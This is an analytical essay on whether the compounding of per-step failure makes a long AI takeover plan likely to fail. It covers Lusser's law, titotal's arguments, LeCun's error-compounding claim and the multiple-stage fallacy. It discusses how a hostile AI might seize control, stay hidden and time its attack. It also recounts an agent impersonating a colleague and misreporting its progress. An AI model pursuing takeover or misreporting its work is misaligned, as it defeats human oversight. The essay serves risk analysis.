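# Multiplying the steps: does the length of an AI takeover plan make it likely to fail?

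## The argument and its assumptions

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems permanently take control of human society against people's wishes. Researchers disagree about how likely it is, partly because they disagree about whether future AI systems will seek power at all, and partly because they disagree about whether such systems could succeed. A takeover plan would presumably have many parts, such as getting money and computing power, staying unnoticed, finding people or machines to do physical work, and overcoming whoever resists. Some sceptics argue that because the AI will have some chance of error at each part, and these chances compound, a long enough plan will probably fail even if the AI is good at every part of it.

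Much of this argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on a theory of what the AI wants or which plan it would pick. But it assumes several things about how plans work, which are easier to see when the argument is written as a numbered list.

### The formal statement

A step is a part of a plan that can succeed or fail. Write n for the number of steps and p for the per-step success rate, the chance that a step succeeds. The argument then runs:

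1. The plan has n steps, and all of them are necessary.
2. The AI succeeds at each step with probability p, which is less than 1.
3. The steps are independent: the outcome of one step tells you nothing about the outcome of another.
4. Any failure is fatal: it ends the whole plan, and nothing can repair it.
5. Therefore the plan succeeds with probability p × p × … × p, with n factors, or pⁿ.

Probabilities run from 0, for something that cannot happen, to 1, for something certain, so 0.95 and 95% are the same number. Counting makes the multiplication easy to follow. Imagine 10,000 attempts at a plan whose steps each succeed 95% of the time. About 9,500 attempts get past the opening step. Of those, 95% get past the next one, which leaves 9,025, and the number keeps shrinking by a twentieth at every step. Call this the product model: a plan's chance of success is the product of the success rates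 of its steps, each taken on its own. It gives these chances of success for a whole plan:

| Per-step success rate (p) | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A plan with enough steps can be likely to fail even if each step is quite reliable. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct drops below one half at 69 steps. At 95% per step, it drops below one half at 14 steps.

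The running example is one entry from the table, a plan of 20 steps with a 95% chance of success at each, which succeeds 36% of the time. The steps are unspecified, and the 95% is not a measurement of any AI. The example makes it possible to change each assumption in turn while holding the others fixed.

The 36% is the chance that all 20 steps succeed. At these rates, an attempt has one failed step on average, and the chance of exactly one failure is 38%. Under the argument, those attempts are complete failures, even though the AI gets 19 of the 20 steps right. If the plan could survive any single failed step, its chance of success would be 74%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on premise 4, although the multiplication attracts most of the attention.

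The argument does not require the steps to be equally hard. If they differ, one multiplies their individual success rates, and a plan with 19 steps at 99% and one at 43% also has about a 36% chance of success. The number of steps, however, depends on how finely the plan is described. In the table, 20 steps at 95% and 100 steps at 99% give nearly the same result because they can describe the same plan. Dividing each of the 20 steps into five smaller ones gives 100 steps without making the plan any harder, so each smaller step must succeed about 99% of the time. A critic who describes the plan in finer detail, and so raises n, must also raise p to match. Keeping p at 95% while raising n from 20 to 100 lowers the estimate from 36% to 0.6% without any new fact about the AI or the plan.

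### The product model and the chain rule

Multiplying probabilities does not in itself require independence. A more general rule covers every case, and it uses conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. With a vertical bar for "given that", the chain rule of probability is:

P(all n steps succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds | step 1 succeeded) × … × P(step n succeeds | all earlier steps succeeded)

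This is a theorem, and it holds whether or not the steps are independent. For example, the chance of drawing two aces in a row from a full pack is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.45%. Using 4/52 for both draws gives 0.59%, which is wrong because one ace has already left the pack.

The product model simplifies the chain rule by replacing each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded, with its overall success rate. Independence justifies this replacement, because if the steps are independent, step 20 is as likely to succeed after 19 successes as it is overall. Everyone in this dispute accepts the chain rule, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in it.

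Suppose the 95% in the running example is an AI's average success rate when each kind of step is tested separately under a wide range of conditions. For step 20, the chain rule requires the success rate in cases where the previous 19 steps all succeeded. If an AI has got that far, then probably either it is capable or its opponents are careless, and either would be a reason to expect a rate above 95%. The rate could also be lower, for instance if each success makes the AI easier to notice. An average from separate tests can't be used to tell whether the rate is higher or lower.

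The 36% estimate doesn't need the independence premise if 95% is the AI's chance of success at each step *given that every earlier step succeeded*. Multiplying these conditional chances is just the chain rule of probability. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models that build on their own earlier answers. It assumes a minimum chance of advancing correctly from any correct point and raises it to the power of the number of steps, which gives a lower bound on success "without independence between steps". Likewise, if the AI's conditional chance of success is at least 95% at every step of the takeover plan, the whole plan has at least a 36% chance of succeeding. But this version makes a stronger claim about p. Defending it requires knowing how well the AI does at the late steps of a plan that has gone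 well so far, and nobody has such data for a takeover plan.

Engineers often state the same rule in terms of failure. The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, and the chance of surviving n steps is the product of (1 − hazard) over all of them. In the running example, the hazard is 5% at every step. The half-life model, which relates an AI's success to the length of its task, also starts from a constant hazard. Wang and colleagues apply the general form of the rule to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They let the hazard depend on everything the agent has done so far. They call pⁿ "only a baseline" because an agent may recover from an error, and dependence between steps can make the true chance of success well above or below pⁿ.

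*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks. The product model would be such a theory if its assumptions held for real agents. It is the natural calculation when only n and p are known, but real agents may not behave as it predicts.

### Lusser's law

The product rule came into engineering through missiles. Høyland and Rausand (1994) recount in *A brief history of reliability* that, according to reports published after the war, the first ten V-1 missiles built in wartime Germany all failed. They blew up on the launching pad or fell short into the English Channel, although their builders had taken care over the quality of the parts. Robert Lusser, called in as a consultant, explained why. If a system works only when all its components work, its reliability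 is the product of the components' reliabilities, and with enough components that product can be low even when each part is very good. Engineers call such components "in series", and the rule is now named after Lusser.

A series system can be less reliable than its least reliable component. For example, two components with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76. According to Høyland and Rausand, American engineers responded to this problem by demanding better materials and designs for the individual components. This raised p in the notation above without changing n, and the systems became more reliable.

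Lusser's law has always required that the components fail independently. PTC's *Product Rule*, a guide from a maker of engineering software, gives the example of two equally strong items that take the same knock during handling or transport. A shock hard enough to break one will probably break the other, so the product rule is invalid. The shock is a common cause, one underlying fact that makes several parts fail together. If the two items always fail together, the pair is as reliable as a single item. In the running example, two such steps would both succeed 95% of the time, compared with 90% under the product model.

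A missile also suits the law because its design fixes which parts it needs and nobody can replace a failed part in flight. Høyland and Rausand similarly note that extensive maintenance cannot make up for low reliability in spacecraft and equipment on the sea floor. Comparing a takeover plan to a V-1 therefore assumes that an AI partway through its plan has about as little ability to recover from a failure as a missile in flight. That may be true of some steps, but it is a separate claim that Lusser's law does not support.

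### Execution chains and premise chains

Discussions of AI takeover multiply probabilities along two kinds of chain, and the calculations look alike. An execution chain is a series of steps that an agent must carry out. A premise chain is a series of claims that a forecaster must believe to accept a conclusion.

Wang and colleagues describe a small office task that illustrates an execution chain. An AI agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, copy the code and start a server. Instead of looking Turner up, the agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. It never copied the code. One bad decision near the start made the rest of the task impossible, which is consistent with the argument.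 The run also shows that the number of steps depends on how they are counted. The assignment has about three steps, but the agent took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent itself.

The best-known premise chain on this subject is in Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones are true:

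| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims |
|---|---|
| Building AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Versions that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
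| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Each entry is conditional on the ones above it, so the calculation uses the chain rule and does not assume independence.

The probabilities in an execution chain differ in kind from those in a premise chain. The 95% in an execution chain is how often an agent succeeds at a certain sort of task. The 65% at the top of Carlsmith's table is a degree of belief, which would change if Carlsmith learned something new, even if no machine changed. An agent whose step fails may notice and respond. A false premise can't be fixed in this way, but the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. Carlsmith acknowledges that catastrophe could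 come about without all six premises holding, which makes the product a lower bound. The multiple-stage fallacy is the supposed mistake of splitting a forecast into stages and multiplying their probabilities to get a misleadingly small number. This criticism applies primarily to premise chains.

A chain of premises is easy to confuse with an execution chain because a single premise can cover a whole execution chain. The steps AI systems would have to take to disempower humanity form an execution chain, and Carlsmith's table covers all of them in its fifth claim, which he puts at 40%. A sceptic who thinks that long plans break down has a reason to lower that one probability. The number of premises in the table doesn't support the sceptic's view, because premises aren't steps that anyone has to carry out.

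### Four assumptions that can fail

The 36% for the execution chain in the running example depends on four assumptions. Premise 4 contains two of them, because a failure is fatal only if it does enough damage to stop the plan and the agent cannot undo it. Any one of the four can be false even if the others are true.

- Independence. Success at one step must be no guide to success at the next. A missing skill or an alert opponent could affect many steps at once, and the plain success rates would then be the wrong numbers to multiply.
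- Necessity of every step. The plan must have no detours. In the terms of the EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, the argument is a conjunctive model, in which an outcome needs several conditions together. In a disjunctive model any one of several conditions is enough. The entry calls both simplifications, since a real disaster might follow from two conditions jointly or from a third alone.
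- Equal consequence. Every failure must do the same damage, enough to end the plan. A clumsily worded message and the exposure of the whole scheme each count as one failed step.
- No second tries. The agent must get one attempt at each step. If it can notice a failed step and put it right in time, which is what recovery means here, then p understates its chance of getting past that step.

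## The view that a long takeover plan would break down

People who expect a long takeover plan to fail rarely rely on the multiplication alone. They usually add a reason to think some of the steps would go badly, and their case depends mostly on that reason. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024), by a computational physicist who uses the pseudonym titotal, gives one of the fullest versions. It restates and extends an earlier post, which argued that the first AGI would be "a buggy mess". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can attempt any task a human can.

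### Steps without training data

The argument starts from the observation that complex software has bugs and even clever people have mental flaws. titotal gives the example of Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and became a creationist late in life. A flaw can survive if it doesn't harm the work its owner cares about. Likewise, an AI's developers will find and fix the flaws that hurt its performance at its job, but they have less reason to look for others. An AI could therefore be superhuman at mathematics and still be "as bad as a dumb human at geopolitics".

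Some of the evidence is dated, since the 2024 post's examples of confident nonsense come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old. Better models don't refute the argument by themselves, though, because it is more about where flaws remain than how many there are.

According to titotal, a takeover would require abilities that nobody has debugged. The AI would have to predict how people across the world would respond to it, and it might have to design new weapons or machines. It would need to run experiments to learn many of the necessary facts, and those experiments could give it away. In comments on the earlier post, titotal called such a plan "multistep, highly complicated" and dependent on many unpredictable people. The plan would also contain "backflip steps", named after the example of an AI that has read every manual on backflips but would probably still fall over the first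 time it tried one in a robot body. There is no training set for running a secret worldwide conspiracy, so the AI would have to gamble on such steps, and it would lose if people discovered it before it was ready.

Commenters objected that AI systems have sometimes gone from mediocre to superhuman within months. titotal replied that this happens in areas like the board game Go, where a program can play against itself at machine speed. Self-driving cars took much longer than expected, partly because developers had to gather experience of freak events on real roads. titotal expects most takeover tasks to resemble driving.

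In the formal argument's notation, this is a claim that p is low at a few particular steps and that failure at those steps ends the plan because it leads to discovery. Even if the AI were almost certain to succeed at all the other steps, the plan would still probably fail.

### Attempting a takeover and winning one

titotal's argument involves two thresholds of ability. An AI above the lower threshold can escape and attempt an attack on humanity. An AI above the higher one can win. titotal thinks the higher threshold is much higher, and expects huge numbers of AIs to fall between the two. As titotal puts it in the 2024 post, it is far easier to think of a plan to destroy humanity than to carry it out. AIs in the gap would produce "warning shots", failed attacks that alert people to the danger. If people then tightened security, later plans would face worse odds.

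titotal gives two reasons why an AI might attack before it could win. One is that waiting is also risky, since people might shut the AI down or a stronger AI with different goals might appear. The other is that some AIs will misjudge the right moment. One simulation has 1,000 hostile AIs, each of which estimates how long it needs to prepare. The right answer is 10 years, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 years. Most of the AIs are roughly right, but the most overconfident one attacks first, typically after about 3.8 years. In a second simulation, developers release AIs over five years, and later models need less preparation and estimate more accurately how much they need. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker is 7.6 years too early.

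titotal presents these simulations as illustrations, and the results change with the inputs. With 10 AIs instead of 1,000, the most likely time of the first attack moves to 7.5 years. With three, the first attack has a decent chance of coming on time. An AI also wins in a version where releases stretch over 50 years and the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one, because even the overconfident early models are still preparing when a capable model arrives. A sudden explosion in intelligence could also leave no time for failed attacks, though titotal considers that extremely unlikely.

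The simulations assume that the AIs' misjudgements are independent. Copies of one model would probably share many of its misjudgements, so a thousand copies might behave more like three attackers than a thousand. The independence assumption therefore matters for different AIs as well as for different steps.

Failed attacks also help only if people respond to them. titotal expects a strong response, and points out that the attacks of September 11, 2001 led to 20 years of extra airport security. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that humanity is not prepared to take full advantage of such events, partly because nobody can analyze in detail what went wrong inside an AI's mind. In either case, the two thresholds mainly help to predict what flawed early AIs would do. An AI above the higher threshold can win by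 definition, so the argument needs a separate reason to think that such an AI will take a long time to arrive.

### LeCun's argument about language models

The best-known use of the product model in AI is not about takeover at all. It appears in LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard by Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. Its target is autoregressive language models, which write their output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The slides picture all possible outputs as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If e is the probability that any token takes the output outside the correct answers, then for an answer of n tokens:

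P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the product model with tokens as steps and 1 − e as the per-step success rate. For any fixed e above zero, the chance of a correct answer approaches zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In social media posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate it. *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023) records his prediction that such models would have a shelf life of about five years. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that he was still calling them "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025. If he were right, an AI built on such a model could hardly write a long correct answer, let alone carry out a long takeover plan.

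The slide states the formula without conditions, but its author has added one when speaking. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in which the slide's author assumed that errors are independent from token to token and acknowledged that this was a strong assumption. He made the same qualification at the AI Action Summit, according to MCnad's *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*. MCnad thinks this assumption is where the argument goes wrong. In the interview, Fridman asked whether the process might instead correct itself and drift back towards the truth. Other critics made a similar point about models that write out their reasoning. Such a model can write a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

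Miranda (2026) reassesses the dispute in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The algebra is valid, but it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. Under those assumptions, even an error rate of 0.1% per token halves the chance of a correct answer about every 700 tokens. Miranda proposes comparing this with a model that can be on track or off track and has some chance of getting back on track at each step. The post reports no results from this comparison, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how much recovery could matter. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token while on track, and a 20% chance of returning at each token while off track. In the long run, it is on track about 95% of the time. Without recovery, its chance of still being on track after 1,000 tokens would be about 0.004%.

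Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in e. It can mean the rate at which a model writes something false, which is measurable, but the model may correct the falsehood later. It can also mean the chance of an error that the model will never correct, which excludes recovery by definition. By the chain rule, the formula then requires only a constant hazard, not full independence. But this second e could be far smaller than the first, and it could fall as the model works, so a language model's visible mistakes are a poor guide to it.

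The long runs of AI agents in 2026 show that the original prediction was wrong. Agents built on language models, which still write one token at a time, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a run takes 100,000 tokens and e is 1%, the formula gives a chance of success below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. For the run to succeed half the time, e would have to be about 7 in a million. Either the models make fatal errors that rarely or they repair most of their errors, so long outputs are not bound to fail. The 2024 slides also listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use as things these models were not good for, and that list is out of date too.

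However, software work suits agents well. An agent can often learn of a mistake within seconds from a failed test, and it can usually try again without losing much. If it botches an attempt to recruit a human accomplice, it may not find out until it is too late to fix the mistake.

Another of LeCun's arguments is closer to titotal's. In the 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the things people will ask, but that the remainder is too varied to cover. On that remainder, he expected the model to produce nonsense. This argument concerns unfamiliar situations and does not depend on the length of the output. A related argument links unfamiliarity to length by claiming that small differences between a model's writing and human writing add up, so a long output may drift away from anything in the training data.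 But text can be unlike the training data without being wrong, so drift alone does not show that the model will fail.

### A version that does not need independence

The sceptic can drop independence and keep the conclusion by working with the conditional success rates in the chain rule. Write qₖ for the rate at step k, and let it include any repairs and second tries, so that a mistake counts as a failure only if the AI never gets past it. The plan's chance of success is then q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, and no factor can be greater than 1. So if m of the steps have conditional success rates of at most c, then:

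P(the plan succeeds) ≤ cᵐ

The other steps can be certain to succeed and this limit still holds. It gives the following maximum chances of success:

| Conditional success rate at the hard steps (c) | 3 hard steps | 5 hard steps | 10 hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

In the running example of a 20-step plan, suppose 15 steps are routine ones at which the AI never fails, and the other five are backflip steps with a conditional success rate of 70% each. The plan then succeeds 17% of the time. This is less than half of the 36% that the product model gives for 20 steps at 95% each, even though most of the steps are now perfectly reliable.

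When the hard steps differ in difficulty, we can more easily work with the hazards, 1 − qₖ, and their sum over the plan, H. Since 1 − h is never greater than exp(−h), the plan's chance of success is at most exp(−H). This limit is 37% when H is 1, 14% when H is 2 and 5% when H is 3. The original running example has 20 hazards of 5%, so H is 1, and its 36% chance of success is just under the 37% limit.

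A long plan can still succeed if the hazards shrink fast enough. Suppose the first step has a hazard of 5% and the hazard halves at every step after that, perhaps because the AI learns as it goes or its opponents grow weaker. The hazards then add up to less than 10%, however many steps there are. The chance of failing somewhere cannot exceed this sum, so the plan succeeds at least 90% of the time. A sceptic therefore has to show that the conditional success rates stay clearly below one at enough steps, because a large number of steps does not by itself make failure likely.

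That is harder to show than it may seem, because success at one backflip step is a reason to expect success at the next. If the AI's conditional success rates at the five hard steps were 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%, the plan would succeed 47% of the time instead of 17%. The limit also assumes that the AI cannot avoid the hard steps, but some critics reply that a competent planner would plan around its own weaknesses.

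### Whether competence carries over to new domains

The conditional rates at the hard steps depend largely on how well general ability transfers to tasks an AI has never practised. Several commenters on titotal's posts thought it would transfer well. One argued that capable people work out for themselves what they need to know in a new field, and saw little reason to expect an AGI to be different. Another expected that an AI trained in many fields would form an accurate picture of the world, including its own weaknesses, and would try to fix those weaknesses.

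A third objection was that companies will train AIs in many of the relevant skills anyway, because they will want AIs that can plan strategy, persuade people, find security holes and run large organisations. In the original argument, titotal had contrasted Bobby Fischer's skill at chess with his belief in conspiracy theories. The commenter argued that running a multinational company has much more in common with taking control of a country than chess has with holding true beliefs about politics. The commenter also noted that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, whereas a person usually improves in only a few fields at a time.

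titotal's main reply was that debugging an AI in one domain guarantees nothing about another. Nobody, for example, will debug the geopolitical skills of an AI that makes paperclips. Nor can an AI simply debug itself, because it has to use its flawed judgement to do so. If it were completely certain that the earth is flat, new evidence would only lead it to invent more elaborate conspiracies. titotal did concede that an AI trained across huge numbers of domains would be far more likely to succeed at takeover than one trained for a specific purpose, while maintaining that any training would leave gaps.

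The concession matters because the leading AI companies now build general-purpose agents, which makes the paperclip example less representative. The reply is also weaker than the argument requires. If success in one domain does not guarantee success in another, the conditional success rates at the hard steps are below 100%, but they could still be 99%. Five steps at 99% would give the plan a 95% chance of success. For the plan's chance to fall below 50%, the average rate at those five steps would have to be about 87% or lower. Success at software tasks is weak evidence about that rate, because an agent writing software can usually test its work before anything depends on it. First attempts at unfamiliar tasks, with slow feedback and people working against the agent, would be much better evidence.

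## The view that multiplying stages misleads

Nobody has measured how often an AI would succeed at the hard steps of a takeover plan, so anyone who estimates the whole plan's chance of success has to guess at those steps. People who warn of the multiple-stage fallacy think such guesses tend to make the product too low. They usually criticise estimates that multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises, but a sceptic who guesses the success rates of an AI's steps is also forecasting and can make some of the same mistakes.

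### Yudkowsky's criticism

Yudkowsky, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, named the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post. His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for US president. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, which makes about 2% overall. By the time of the Facebook post, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on future events, put it at 74%. Trump later won the nomination.

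Yudkowsky mainly objects that people don't condition far enough on the earlier stages. The chain rule requires the chance that Trump passes stage five given that he has already passed four, and if he has, he is probably a stronger candidate than he looked in August. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead estimated how Trump would do in the spring based on his existing picture of him.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a candidate is weak and has a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance that the candidate is strong and has a 90% chance of passing each stage. The chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the conditional chances for the six stages are 50%, 58%, 68%, 77%, 83% and 87%. Their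 product is 11%, about seven times the product of six stages at 50%. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, which is close to the markets' figure.

Even 11% is low, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been reasonable in August 2015. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone doesn't prove Silver was wrong. The gap between 25% and 74% matters more, because it shows how far people's estimates for the late stages moved once they had seen the early ones. Yudkowsky adds that knowing the rule may not help much, since people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

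He also argues that people forget an outcome may have alternative routes, which make some of the listed stages unnecessary, although he doesn't think this did much harm in Silver's case. His other criticism is that people prefer middling probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%. If a forecaster divides it into six stages, the conditional probabilities must average about 89%, and with twelve stages about 94%. A forecaster who never goes above 80% will arrive at 26% at most with six stages and 7% at most with twelve. Anyone who wants a low answer therefore has a motive to list more stages.

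Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about 90% and 80% for his last two stages, and both numbers would have sounded rash. But multiplying modest probabilities can produce an extreme one, so someone trying not to be overconfident can end up almost certain that an event won't happen.

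### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong, given each a probability and concluded that cryonics probably wouldn't work. Yudkowsky called this an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

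Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had conditioned each estimate on all the earlier steps going well, and had explained this in a footnote. For instance, his estimate that the cryonics company would go out of business covered only cases where society had not already collapsed. He had also given a low probability to simulating a person being too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He knew of no alternative routes that added much, and put the chance of reviving the frozen body itself, rather than scanning the brain and simulating it, below 0.1%.

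Kaufman conceded a point about middling numbers. His original model had so many categories for "other" problems that together they made up a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected this in a later version. He denied wanting a low answer. Before calculating, he had set a threshold above which he would sign up for cryonics, and he had hoped to reach it.

A comment on Yudkowsky's post explains why a footnote about conditioning might not be enough. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that a person would get frozen and stay frozen without mishap. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. A large industry would also make it more likely that someone develops revival technology. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and account for each one in some 30 estimates. He agrees that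 this is really hard and says it is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

But Kaufman still thinks the method is good, because it makes people think through what has to happen and protects them from overoptimistic planning. His evidence is the conversion funnel, the series of stages between, say, visiting a shop's website and buying something. Businesses estimate the rate at each stage and multiply, and according to Kaufman they do much better this way than by guessing the overall rate. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, similarly recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

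A shop with a sales funnel can count how many visitors reach the checkout and how many of those pay. The second count includes only people who passed the earlier stages, so the two counts give the conditional probability that the chain rule needs, and nobody has to guess it. No such counts exist for cryonics or for an AI takeover. The success of funnels therefore supports multiplying measured conditional rates more than it supports multiplying guesses.

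Other defenders point out that the chain rule is a theorem, and joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule is false. They are right about the theorem, and Yudkowsky doesn't deny it. He objects to the numbers people put into the rule. But the name "multiple stage fallacy" makes it tempting to dismiss any forecast that has several stages without saying which number is wrong. Two disputed examples also don't show that such forecasts usually come out too low. Kaufman asked for more cases of the method succeeding or failing, and collecting them would be the right way to find out.

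### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith discusses most of these problems in the report where he multiplied the probabilities of six premises to get a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He worries that readers may fail to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones, and that people's reluctance to give high probabilities will make the answer depend on the number of premises. He would add a percentage point or two to allow for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives to build it were weak. He also warns that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true.

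Carlsmith wrote a shorter version with three premises to check whether the number of premises mattered. He gave 65% to advanced AI becoming feasible, 35% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and 20% to the unsafe ones then disempowering humanity. The product is again about 5%. This is weak evidence that the original is unbiased, because he chose both sets of numbers and tried to keep them consistent. He also doubts that the shorter version does much to remove bias, as he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises. Giving the two versions to different groups of people would be a better test.

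The product is also very sensitive to modest changes in the probabilities. With low and high estimates for the premises, Carlsmith's answer ranges from about 1% to about 40%. His later revision to more than 10% need not mean that he changed his mind much about any one premise. The product would have doubled if he had raised his first five numbers from 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and left the sixth alone.

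Several reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the six premises, and one critic of the method checked how these were correlated. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, meaning that reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give a high probability to the other. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, the chance of at least 13 positive ones would be 0.4%.

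The critic warned readers to put almost no trust in this test. The 15 correlations all come from the same few reviewers and the same six lists of numbers, so they are not independent. The critic also had to leave out one reviewer and fill in some numbers for another, and wondered whether the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

Even a reliable correlation would mainly be a fact about the reviewers. The critic explains it by saying that a few general beliefs affect many of the answers. For example, someone who expects sudden jumps in technology may think both that AI will be hard to make safe and that an unsafe AI would take over. A forecaster who is unsure which reviewers have the better general beliefs should therefore move towards the pessimists after imagining that several premises the pessimists thought likely came true. Suppose half the reviewers give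 every premise 90% and half give every premise 40%. Averaging their answers for each premise gives 65%, and six premises at 65% make 7.5%. Averaging their final answers gives 27%. Neither calculation shows which reviewers are right, but the first leaves out each reviewer's tendency to be optimistic or pessimistic across all the premises.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Harms

A more recent chain of premises comes from *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a review of Yudkowsky's book by a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. He lists five ways humanity might avoid losing everything to AI. Alignment here means giving an AI goals compatible with human interests.

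| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance that it works, if the earlier ones don't | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find better methods that align them | 70% | 30% |
| People catch a dangerous AI in time and shut the technology down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

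A catastrophe requires all five to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog finds even 2.6% appalling, but it is far below what the book's authors believe.

He answered the charge of committing the multiple-stage fallacy in advance. He said that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages", and that even if there are no warning shots and the AIs are misaligned, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies. In Silver's forecast, by contrast, he thought that passing three stages made it very likely that Trump would pass the rest. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply at all. An argument with five stages, each with a 90% chance of holding, has only a 59% chance of holding overall.

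Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that people can say they are conditioning without actually doing it. His best example is the pair of stages about alignment. The third row of the table applies only if ordinary training has already failed. Yet the review's reasons for expecting better methods to work include steering AIs with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward that was already part of the second row. Since that training has failed by the third row, reinforcement learning should count for less as a reason for hope there.

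Harms suggests combining the two rows, which would give alignment a 91% chance of success. Combining them doesn't change the product, but it makes the claim easier to judge. Someone who is comfortable saying 70% twice may hesitate to say that researchers have a 91% chance of solving alignment in time. If the combined figure were 70%, the chance of catastrophe would be 8.6%.

A commenter on Harms's post, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, objected that Harms had read the second row too narrowly. Harms took it to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. The commenter thought the blogger was using the term as shorthand for all current methods. Harms conceded that much of his section on ordinary training might then fail. But the broader reading makes the double counting worse, because more of the methods that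 could have filled the third row have already failed in the second.

Harms objects to the fourth row for a different reason. He says that for people to shut the technology down, an AI must be scary, and people must notice, unite against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He then quotes the blogger's own arithmetic, in which five things with an 80% chance each have about a one in three chance of all happening. Harms criticises this method elsewhere in the post, and the same objections apply here. A government frightened enough to fight an AI would probably also be frightened enough to ban it, so the later chances should be higher once the earlier steps have happened. If Harms's figure were right anyway, it would raise the blogger's 2.6% to 4.4%, or to 15% when combined with the 70% figure for alignment.

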